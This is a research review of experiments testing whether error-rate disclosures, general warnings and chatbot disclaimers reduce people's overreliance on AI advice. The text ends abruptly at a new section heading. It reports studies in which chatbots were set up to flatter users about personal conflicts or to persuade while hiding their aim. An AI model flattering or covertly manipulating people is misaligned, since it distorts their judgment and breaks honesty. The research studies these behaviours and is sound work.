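No hiring experiment published up to 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between warnings about AI errors and reminders of responsibility. The closest is a study proposed by Gao, Xu and Liu (2025) in *How Input Explanation and Bias Forewarning Shape Users' Overreliance on AI*. It would warn some users that a hiring system may be biased and vary how fully the system explains the information it uses. It would measure how well people detect bias and how inclined they are to stop monitoring the system. The abstract describes this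 design but reports no results.

Other researchers have studied biased hiring advice without testing either message. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI systems that favoured applicants of particular races. People's choices closely followed the recommendations, whichever way the bias went. According to the trade magazine HCAMag, in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, names and affiliations signalled their race, and bias dropped 13% with one intervention. That intervention was meant to reduce discrimination by the participants, so the result is little evidence about warnings that the AI makes mistakes. Kuhl and Bush (2025) had people make 60 hiring decisions, first alone, then with biased recommendations and finally alone again, to see how the advice affected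 their judgment over time. They varied whether the recommendations came with explanations.

The hiring study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach shows why a general instruction to check may not be enough when the error is a bias. One version of the software rated Turkish applicants ten percentage points lower than equally qualified German applicants. When the researchers asked directly about bias, about 60% of the participants who used this version had not noticed it. Participants changed the biased scores more than people who used the unbiased version changed theirs, but they corrected only part of the bias. For example, they raised one Turkish applicant's score for a manager's post by an average of 4.7 points.

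A recruiter can spot a missing qualification, like those in the dashboard experiment, by reading one applicant's file, but can detect bias against a group only by comparing applicants with similar qualifications. A recruiter who heeded a warning and opened every file could still miss that the software gives one group lower scores for the same experience.

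## Does telling people how often the AI is wrong protect them from its errors?

Kupfer and colleagues warned participants that the dashboard might make errors, but didn't say how many to expect. A stated error rate could help people who trust a system too much. Vicente and Matute tested a stated rate in one experiment and a general warning in two others. Their simulated AI was biased, but people could spot each error by looking closely at a single picture. This made its bias easier to catch than that of hiring software that marks down one group of applicants.

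### An AI that is always wrong about one kind of sample

In Experiment 1, the tissue-sample task with 175 students, all ten of the AI's errors were on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The AI was wrong on every sample with this mixture, but the researchers' message gave its overall error rate of 16.7%, rounded to 20%.

The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice round without the AI, so the remaining students knew how to classify the samples. They also ensured that the AI got the first ten samples right, because an early mistake might have lowered trust in it regardless of the message.

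After 60 samples, the students learned that the AI had been switched off, and they classified another 25 on their own. Five of these had the mixture that the AI had always misclassified. A student who still got them wrong may have adopted the AI's error. Vicente and Matute had seen this carry-over in earlier research and mainly wanted to find out whether a message could prevent it.

The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong. In Experiments 2 and 3, these were samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells.

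| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

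### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"?

In Experiment 1, students who read "20% wrong" followed the AI's errors less than half as often as students who read nothing about its accuracy. To test the differences, Vicente and Matute divided the samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI on and one with it off. The only significant comparison between groups was in the second block, where students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students with no information (p = 0.022).

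The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. Students with no information then made more errors in the second block than in the first, while the other groups' errors stayed fairly steady. The stated rate may have kept students cautious as they got used to the AI, though it's hard to be sure with five samples per block.

The experiment leaves open whether stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, although Vicente and Matute conclude that it does. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was far from significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 19 percentage points, based on the published averages. The "80% correct" group also did not differ significantly from the group given no information.

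Even the benefit of the "20% wrong" message depends somewhat on the analysis. Half of the students learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and half learned the opposite, so the AI's mistakes were false alarms for some students and missed diagnoses for others. Students followed the false alarms more often than the missed diagnoses. When the researchers accounted for this and analyzed the whole period with the AI on, the difference among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

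Earlier studies differ on whether the wording of an AI's error rate matters. Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance*, found that people accepted an AI's suggestions more when its performance was not stated. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song also compared "20% error rate" with "80% accuracy" and found that both lowered trust and acceptance, with no difference between them. Vicente and Matute also describe an older experiment by Lacson and colleagues, in which the wording affected how people used an aid for spotting a letter among other letters.

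Kim and Song measured acceptance of the AI's suggestions in general, so their result could reflect people rejecting good suggestions as well as bad ones. The tissue experiment measured the two separately. On samples with the reverse mixture of colours, where the AI was right, students erred 7% of the time when told "20% wrong", 6% when told "80% correct" and 5% when given no information. Over all 60 samples, these groups averaged about 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 mistakes per student, respectively. Telling students the AI's error rate therefore seems to have improved their decisions slightly, without making them reject correct advice more often.

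But this task could hardly have shown any harm from distrust, because a student who doubted a correct recommendation could look at the picture and reach the same answer. A doctor who distrusts a correct reading of a difficult scan may choose a wrong diagnosis instead.

Students' beliefs about the AI don't explain the results. After the task, the "80% correct" group estimated the AI's error rate at 35% on average, and the "20% wrong" group estimated it at 27%. If doubting the AI's accuracy were enough to protect people, the "80% correct" group should have made the fewest errors.

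### A general warning works once, then hardly at all

Experiment 2 tested a warning that gave no error rate on 198 people recruited online. Everyone read that recommendations from AI systems can help reduce human error. The warned group also read that these systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations.

The warned group made significantly fewer errors on the samples with wrong advice (p = 0.005). With the AI on, the average error rate was about 30% without the warning and 17% with it. On the reverse mixture, where the advice was right, warned and unwarned people both had error rates of about 6%, so again the warning had no visible downside. Warned people were also more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations (93%, compared with 82% of unwarned people).

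The unwarned group had read only praise for such systems, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a warning to a positive message. The warning might make less difference for users who have read nothing about the AI's merits.

Experiment 3 repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI. This time, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. When the AI's advice was wrong, warned people misclassified 32% of the samples and unwarned people 35%. People without the AI misclassified only 4% of those samples, so the samples were easy and the AI caused nearly all the errors.

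The AI did help people with the reverse mixture. People without its advice misclassified 13% of those samples, while people with it misclassified 5% if they had been warned and 3% if they had not. But over all 60 samples, people with the AI averaged nearly four mistakes, whether or not they had read the warning, and people without it averaged about two.

The warning worked in Experiment 2 but not in Experiment 3, and chance may account for much of the difference. The wording was identical, and both experiments recruited people through the same website. The main change to the instructions was a note about whether the AI was on or off, which seems unlikely to have cancelled the warning. Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect is about 3 to 22 percentage points in Experiment 2 and −9 to 15 points in Experiment 3, so the two ranges overlap a good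 deal. Pooling the experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 16.

A modest effect of this kind would leave most of the overreliance in place. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), reported in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, that used a fuller warning. Participants learned about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and read that they could change or contradict its advice, but they still followed incorrect recommendations.

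That experiment, by Vered and colleagues, was designed to compare different explanations of the AI's advice, using a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce how often people followed wrong advice and sometimes increased it, although they often made decisions more accurate overall and saved time. Participants seem to have received the warning whichever explanations they saw, so the experiment does not show that the warning was useless, because nobody knows how often unwarned people would have followed the same errors.

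### Did the warning stop people adopting the AI's error?

In Experiment 3, the warning barely helped while the AI was on, but Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced how much the AI's errors carried over once it was off. Unwarned people then misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 15% for warned people and 6% for people who had never had the AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from the AI's bias. They compared each AI group with people who had never had the AI. Unwarned people made significantly more errors than this comparison group (p = 0.001), but warned people did not (p = 0.485).

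This is weak evidence because the difference that matters, between warned and unwarned people, was not significant. The warned group's error rate was 9 points below that of the unwarned group and 9 points above that of people without the AI. The second difference was not significant either, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't mean that two groups are the same, so the results don't show that the warning fully protected people or that it did nothing.

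A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Here, the statistical correction also made significance hard to reach, because it allowed for all 36 possible comparisons among nine averages (three groups in three blocks). This is a reasonable precaution against false positives, but it makes a non-significant result even weaker evidence that two groups are equal. Without the correction, the difference between warned people and those who had never had the AI would have been significant (p of about 0.04), and by that standard warned people did carry over the AI's error.

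Comparing warned and unwarned people directly gives a reduction of 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 18 before any correction. The warning may therefore have halved the excess errors or had no effect.

Experiment 2 better supports the conclusion. Carry-over errors were 14% with the warning and 28% without it, a difference of 14 points (interval roughly 5 to 23). Pooling the two experiments gives a difference of about 12 points (5 to 18). The warning probably reduced carry-over somewhat, although the argument from Experiment 3 alone doesn't show it.

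Warned people followed the AI almost as often as unwarned people while it was on, but the warning still reduced later errors. Warned people may have accepted the AI's recommendations without coming to believe in the rule behind them, and so found it easier to return to their own judgment. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The warning did not clearly protect people on ambiguous samples. After the AI was turned off, everyone classified five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, warned people classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's earlier errors and unwarned people classified 66% that way, a difference that was not significant. The stated error rate made no significant difference in Experiment 1 either.

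### A lie detector that is usually wrong

The tissue samples were easy to classify and the AI was usually right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy information on a task that people find hard, with an AI that was sometimes worse than guessing.

They asked 545 people to read transcripts from a 1950s American game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer truthfully. In one episode, the contestants claimed to be a mountaineer, and a questioner asked the height of Mount Whitney. One answered 20,000 feet, while the others gave figures between 14,400 and 14,500.

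Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw five guesses from an AI, GPT-4, and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They earned a $3 bonus if their final answer on a randomly chosen transcript was correct. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the participants learned how many of the five the AI had got right, but not which ones.

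| | AI right in 1 of 5 | AI right in 2 of 5 | AI right in 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | 21.5% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | 13.6% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Correct before and after advice, accuracy hidden | 30.1%, then 25.5% | 39.8%, then 37.5% | 37.4%, then 47.9% |
| Correct before and after advice, accuracy disclosed | 25.5%, then 25.1% | 41.8%, then 44.0% | 36.2%, then 46.2% |

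When people did not know how bad the worst AI was, its advice lowered their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. When they knew, they switched less often and their accuracy barely changed. The difference between the two changes in accuracy was significant (p = 0.028). Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as people recovering their own ability.

However, people finished with about 25% of their answers correct whether or not they were told the worst AI's accuracy (p = 0.88). The group that was told had started lower, before it learned anything about the AI. The researchers assigned people at random, so that gap was presumably due to chance. It still complicates the result, because the group that started higher had more right answers to lose by switching to the AI's bad advice. Like Malin and colleagues' regression, the statistical test appears to treat several answers from the same person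 as independent.

By contrast, when the AI was right in two cases out of five, people who knew its accuracy finished with significantly more correct answers (44.0% compared with 37.5%, p = 0.049), but they did not improve significantly more on their own first guesses (p = 0.087). Together, the results suggest that disclosing a poor AI's accuracy prevents some harm, although the evidence that people switched their answers less often is stronger than the evidence that they made better decisions.

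Some people still followed the worst AI after learning that it was right only one time in five. They would have done better to pick a contestant at random. People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had little confidence in their own, perhaps because any advice seemed better than a guess.

The disclosure was also unusually precise because it gave the AI's score on the transcripts the person was reading. The maker of a real product can usually report only how well it did on earlier cases, which may have been easier or harder than the user's own.

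### When accuracy information changes a decision

Bhattacharya and colleagues use a simple model to explain why disclosure reduced switching for the two weaker AIs but not for the best one. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability pᵢ and expects the AI to be right with probability pₑ, while the AI is actually right with probability pₐ.

- If the person doesn't know the AI's accuracy, they switch to its answer when pₑ > pᵢ.
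- If they know its accuracy, they switch when pₐ > pᵢ.

Leaving ties aside, disclosure changes the decision only if pᵢ lies between pₑ and pₐ. For example, someone who is 50% sure of an answer and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will switch to the AI's answer. If they learn that it is right only 20% of the time, they will keep their own. If they learn that it is right 70% of the time, they will still switch.

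Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right in about three cases out of five, whichever AI they had. That estimate was right for the best AI but much too optimistic for the others. The model therefore fits the pattern of switching well.

In the model, accuracy information can also increase reliance. Someone who is 70% sure of their own answer and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will ignore it, but may follow it after learning it is right 90% of the time. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies of AI-assisted decisions in which accuracy information could increase people's reliance on the system. A company that publishes a low error rate may therefore make its users less careful.

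The model assumes that people know their own accuracy, but participants overestimated theirs. Their average confidence in their first guesses was about 62%, while only 35% of those guesses were right. Telling people how accurate the AI is doesn't correct this overconfidence, which matters most when the AI is at its most accurate. Anyone who copied all of the best AI's answers would have scored 60%, but people who knew its accuracy scored 46%. They improved on their first guesses but still rejected a lot of good advice.

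A false warning can also cause underreliance. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a model after a warning about bias, even though the model was fair. Gaba and colleagues suggest that such a warning can outweigh people's own observations of the model's performance.

People's own experience with an AI may sometimes outweigh a positive description of it. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that users forgave small mistakes more readily when someone had described the AI as competent, but lost trust after a major mistake however positive the description. This research was about trust, so it does not show whether people then made better decisions.

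### Why an error rate is not enough

An overall error rate helps people decide whether to use an AI at all. If the AI is less accurate than a person working alone, and that person can't tell its good advice from its bad advice, they should ignore it. Disclosure could help people with the worst lie detector in this way, because they could ignore it without knowing which of its answers were wrong.

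Most AI tools that people keep using are right more often than that, and then an error rate can mislead people who can't check the advice. Suppose that an AI chooses between two possible answers and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A person who follows every recommendation gets 80 right. Another person learns that 20% of the recommendations are wrong and overrides 20 of them at random. On average, 64 of the 80 recommendations they follow are right, and 4 of the 20 they override are wrong:

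64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions

This person accepts 16 of the AI's 20 errors instead of all 20, so overreliance falls from 100% to 80%. But they also reject 16 correct recommendations, so their accuracy drops from 80% to 68%. To benefit from the warning, they would have to override more wrong recommendations than correct ones.

In the tissue task, people could do this by looking at the picture. Students given no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, so those told it was 20% can't have learned much that they wouldn't have found out themselves. Telling them more likely worked by prompting them to look carefully. However, the researchers asked for the estimates only after the task, when students had already seen the errors.

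Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the warning barely worked in Experiment 3, where people could classify the samples almost perfectly without help. The students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges to check, yet they followed many wrong directives even after training about automation errors. A warning can help when checking is easy, but only if people actually check.

Checking was harder in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, where people had to compare an applicant's file with the job description to find a missing qualification. In the lie-detection experiment, people had the full transcript and were still right only about a third of the time. Reading it more carefully might have helped a little, but they had no gauge or picture that settled the answer.

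These experiments don't show whether a specific error rate works better than a general warning, because none of them randomly assigned people to one or the other within the same study. The "20% wrong" message reduced errors by 16 points, and the general warning reduced them by about 13 and 3 points, but these figures come from different experiments. Experiment 1 tested Spanish-speaking students, while the other two recruited different samples of English speakers online and gave the comparison groups different texts.

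Neither message described where the AI failed, and that information would probably have been more useful. In Experiment 1, the AI always misclassified one mixture, so "20% wrong" greatly understated the risk on that mixture and overstated it on the others. A message such as "check samples that are only slightly lighter than dark" would have directed people to the errors. Standard chatbot disclaimers usually give neither an error rate nor a type of question to watch for.

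Another way to be specific is to show how confident the AI is in each recommendation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that once people could see an AI's confidence levels, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. An overall error rate can't produce this pattern by itself, because it is the same for every recommendation.

Confidence levels help only if they tend to be lower when the AI is wrong. An AI with a systematic bias, like the one in the tissue task, might report high confidence in all its mistakes. Users who checked only the low-confidence recommendations would then miss those mistakes.

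## Do disclaimers on chatbot answers change what people accept?

The aids in the older experiments gave a directive, a rating or a label, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons for its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT explained its answers by default, and participants considered the explanations important for judging whether it was reliable. But a wrong answer can come with an equally fluent explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that chatbots often sound confident, tend to agree with the user, and cover so many subjects that people may think the chatbots are competent in all of them.

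The warnings also differ, because Vicente and Matute's participants read theirs once, before the task, while a chatbot's disclaimer usually stays on the screen in the same words whatever the user asks. Warnings that depend on the question have become rare. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of 500 health questions in which only about 1% of the answers from 2025 models included a statement that the chatbot was not qualified to give medical advice.

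### Logic questions and jars of beans

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of changing a chatbot's advice. The 400 participants, all in the United States, each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then read previously prepared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, and the suggested estimates ranged from far too low to far too high.

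The control group saw a direct recommendation, such as "Option A", and an explanation supporting it, with no warning. They may still have known that chatbots make mistakes, since about 70% of all participants used chatbots at least monthly and many had probably seen a disclaimer before. They also had to commit to their own answer first, which may have made them rely on the advice less than people usually do.

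The other three groups saw the same kind of advice with one change:

- **Disclaimer:** The advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and added that the chatbot might not know the user's full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** A language model writes a piece of a word at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. The researchers coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was below about 61%. Participants learned that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen the words.
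- **Implicit answer:** The advice argued for one of the options without naming it, or gave the steps of an estimate without the final calculation.

The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "accepted" means people moved their estimate more than halfway towards the suggested number, and advice was "good" if following it would have improved their estimate. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

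| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Logic: right advice rejected | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: bad advice accepted | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Jars: good advice rejected | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |

The published p-value for the last figure in the table is 0.17, which seems too high for such a large difference from the control group and may be a misprint.

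On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the rate at which people accepted right advice by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people accepted both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). Neither of the other two changes improved the ratio significantly.

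This is encouraging but weak evidence for the disclaimer. It comes from only two logic questions, and the separate changes in overreliance and underreliance were not significant. The researchers also made 12 comparisons of this ratio. For each intervention, they made one for the logic questions and three for the jars, using different definitions of acceptance. One result at p = 0.04 among 12 could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance.

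The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so they could only think through the question again.

On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting accepted 18 fewer of every 100 wrong recommendations than the control group, but also 14 fewer of every 100 right ones. Rejecting a right recommendation always left them with a wrong answer, while rejecting a wrong one helped only if their first answer had been right, as 36% of all first answers were. If that share was about 40% among people who disagreed with wrong advice, the 18 extra rejections of wrong advice saved about 7 right answers, and the 14 extra rejections of right advice lost 14. By the same calculation, the disclaimer added about 10 right answers in 200.

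In the experiment, none of the three interventions significantly changed final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right before the chatbot's advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's.

### More confident after a bad decision

Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice than when they chose correctly (p = 0.02, across all groups). Within the individual groups, the difference was significant only with highlighting.

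The disclaimer did better on changes in confidence. Among people who followed the advice on a logic question, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.04). This difference was not significant in any other group. It also did not appear for the jars, so a disclaimer can't be relied on to make people doubt wrong advice more than right advice.

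People rated the advice as less helpful when any of the three changes was made. Highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and of how confident it made them. The disclaimer took hardly any extra time, while the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars, so a company would find the disclaimer much easier to adopt, even if its benefit is uncertain.

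### ChatGPT's own disclaimer

Two experiments used ChatGPT's own warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT, and could switch. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and those who didn't changed 15.3%.

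The title overstates the evidence. The researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student who switched was not necessarily accepting an error. Few students switched even without the warning, which left little room for it to reduce switching. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

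In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same disclaimer on readers of a one-sided article in favour of "trickle-down economics", the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the article. In the first experiment, with 603 people in six groups, the disclaimer appeared after the article and had no significant effect on trust in AI or agreement with the article's claims.

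A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI systems can be biased and invent facts, lowered trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A second experiment, with 620 people, gave a similar result for a fuller version of the passage (p = 0.071 for influence). A short correction that called the article misleading and described criticisms of the theory reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008). However, the effects of the correction and the passage did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that the correction worked better. People who received both agreed less with the article's claims than people who received only one.

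Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues also found that a disclaimer saying the chatbot's training data were uncertain had no significant effect on trust. In their experiment, 508 people used a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and people's earlier attitudes mattered more for trust than the disclaimer did.

### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

Some warnings name the kind of failure to expect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two such warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong,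 and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no measurable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Both specific warnings significantly lowered perceived objectivity, by 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much, 0.08 and 0.09, but these effects were not significant. Their confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest, so a small benefit remains possible. The warnings had even less effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

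Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a disclosure with a much larger effect. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a disclosure, the conversation moved their opinions 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points). Opinions moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

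The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group already knew that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. The instructions did give people new information about that particular conversation. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so people may have discounted sound arguments along with weak ones, and opinions on policy have no correct answers to check this against.

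### Describing an AI as having values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a message about the AI's values rather than its errors. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, for example about a favourite food. GPT-4o suggested the next few words, which people could accept by pressing a key. Some participants first saw bar charts of "the AI's values", such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers made the charts from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions.

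The AI wrote 36.4% of the average text in the baseline group and 23.8% in one of the three groups that saw the values, a significant reduction. The reduction was not significant in the other two groups, including one that saw the AI's values beside their own.

The charts may not explain the successful group's result, because that group answered a 15-question survey about their own values after writing, while the baseline group answered it before. Another group took the survey first, like the baseline group, and then saw the same charts. Comparing that group with the baseline is a cleaner test of the charts, and it showed no significant reduction. The statistical test also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent.

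Even if the charts worked, the experiment measured how much AI text people used, not whether they accepted wrong advice. Most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values shown. People who write more of a text themselves may make it more distinctive, but that is weak evidence of whether they would catch a false statement.

### Advisers that an organisation endorses

People may be less suspicious of a chatbot on the website of their bank, hospital or university because they assume that the organisation has checked it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 relevant studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that information about where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. ("Hallucinations" are plausible but false statements that a language model produces.)

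This review does not add a new test of disclaimers, and only three of the 18 studies it covers tested a general disclaimer: those by Bo and colleagues, Kıyak and colleagues, and Spearing and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that few studies directly examine advisers that an organisation endorses. The more promising result is from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

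According to the review, it is hard to tell where a warning fails because nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether they became sceptical or checked the answer. A company whose disclaimer doesn't work therefore can't tell from these studies which step to fix.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that warned users on its login page, but not during conversations, that its answers could be false. The authors expected users to be less cautious with this chatbot than with ChatGPT and to notice fewer errors. But comparing the two products can't isolate the effect of where the warning appeared, because the university's name and the chatbot's design could also affect how cautious people are.

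### Does the effect fade?

A repeated disclaimer will probably lose its effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulation by chatbots, summarises research showing that people respond less to computer security warnings the more often they see them, although varying a warning's appearance slows the decline. Bo and colleagues compare disclaimers to hospital alarms, which staff learn to ignore when too many are false. They suggest that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also think their disclosure could become less effective with repetition.

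None of these chatbot experiments measured such a decline. Bo and colleagues' participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, and the conversations about personal conflicts lasted eight turns. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people with and without a disclaimer for weeks and plant errors in the chatbot's answers at the beginning and end. If the disclaimer's effect faded, the difference in how often the two groups accepted those errors would shrink.

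ChatGPT's disclaimer may have failed in short experiments because regular users have stopped noticing it, or because they notice it but already know what it tells them. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that a disclaimer's effect fades over time either. Larger text could help if users have stopped noticing the disclaimer, but not if they already know what it says.

The evidence on where to place a disclaimer is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in normal or bold type, or no disclaimer. Placement did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who had seen one, so these ratings are a poor measure of influence. Some participants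 said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest, so disclaimers might increase trust. The study did not test whether people accepted wrong advice.

### A fixed line or a signal that varies

A fixed disclaimer, like the "Verify" prompt in the flight simulator, appears with both right and wrong answers. A signal that varies with the answer can show people which answers to check first.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. Then 43% of the 28 flagged answers are wrong, compared with 11% of the 72 unflagged ones. A user with time to check only 28 answers would examine 12 wrong ones by checking those that were flagged, but only 5 or 6 on average by picking at random. They would still miss the other 8 errors, and the absence of a flag might make them less likely to look.

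The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment varied from word to word, but it may have been a poor guide to errors. A low probability can mean only that the model could have phrased something differently, such as "large" instead of "big". The researchers also manipulated which answer the model recommended, so its word probabilities may have had little to do with whether that answer was right. These problems could explain why highlighting made people warier of both right and wrong advice, so the result doesn't show that a better signal would fail.

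Spearing and colleagues' correction was specific to the article, so whoever wrote it had to know the article was misleading. A chatbot company can't do this for every new answer. Links to sources are more practical because they give users somewhere to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, broken links, poor sources and changes in ChatGPT's answer lowered some people's confidence, but participants changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 instances, and changes in confidence did not match changes in answers.

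## Do higher stakes or a duty to justify decisions make people use AI advice better?

People usually lose nothing by ignoring a disclaimer or a reminder of responsibility. Mistakes have greater consequences for them when their pay depends on being right, when they will have to explain their decisions, or when they are liable for the damage. Several recent experiments have tested the effect of tying pay to accuracy. Much less evidence exists on the duty to justify decisions, and the work on liability described below is theoretical.

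### Why money might help

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to explain why a sensible person might accept advice that is worse than their own judgment. Working out an answer takes effort, and accepting the AI's answer does not. Suppose a person gains γ for a right decision and loses β for a wrong one, and the effort of working it out is worth λ to them. They would be right with probability P_H on their own, and the AI is right with probability P_AI. They are better off accepting the advice whenever:

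P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

For example, suppose someone would be right 80% of the time alone and has an AI that is right 70% of the time. They gain 5 pence for a right answer, lose 5 pence for a wrong one, and would pay 2 pence to avoid the effort of working it out. Their own answer is worth an average of 1 penny more than the AI's (10% of the 10-pence difference between right and wrong), which is less than the effort is worth to them, so they accept the AI's answer even though their own would be more likely to be right. If the gain and the loss both rise to 20 pence, their own answer is worth 4 pence more, so they work it out themselves.

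In this model, higher stakes reduce overreliance because they make the effort worthwhile. But the model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are, and that effort gives them a better answer than the AI's. If they can't beat the AI by thinking harder, higher stakes give them no reason to try.

### Pressure to spot fake reviews

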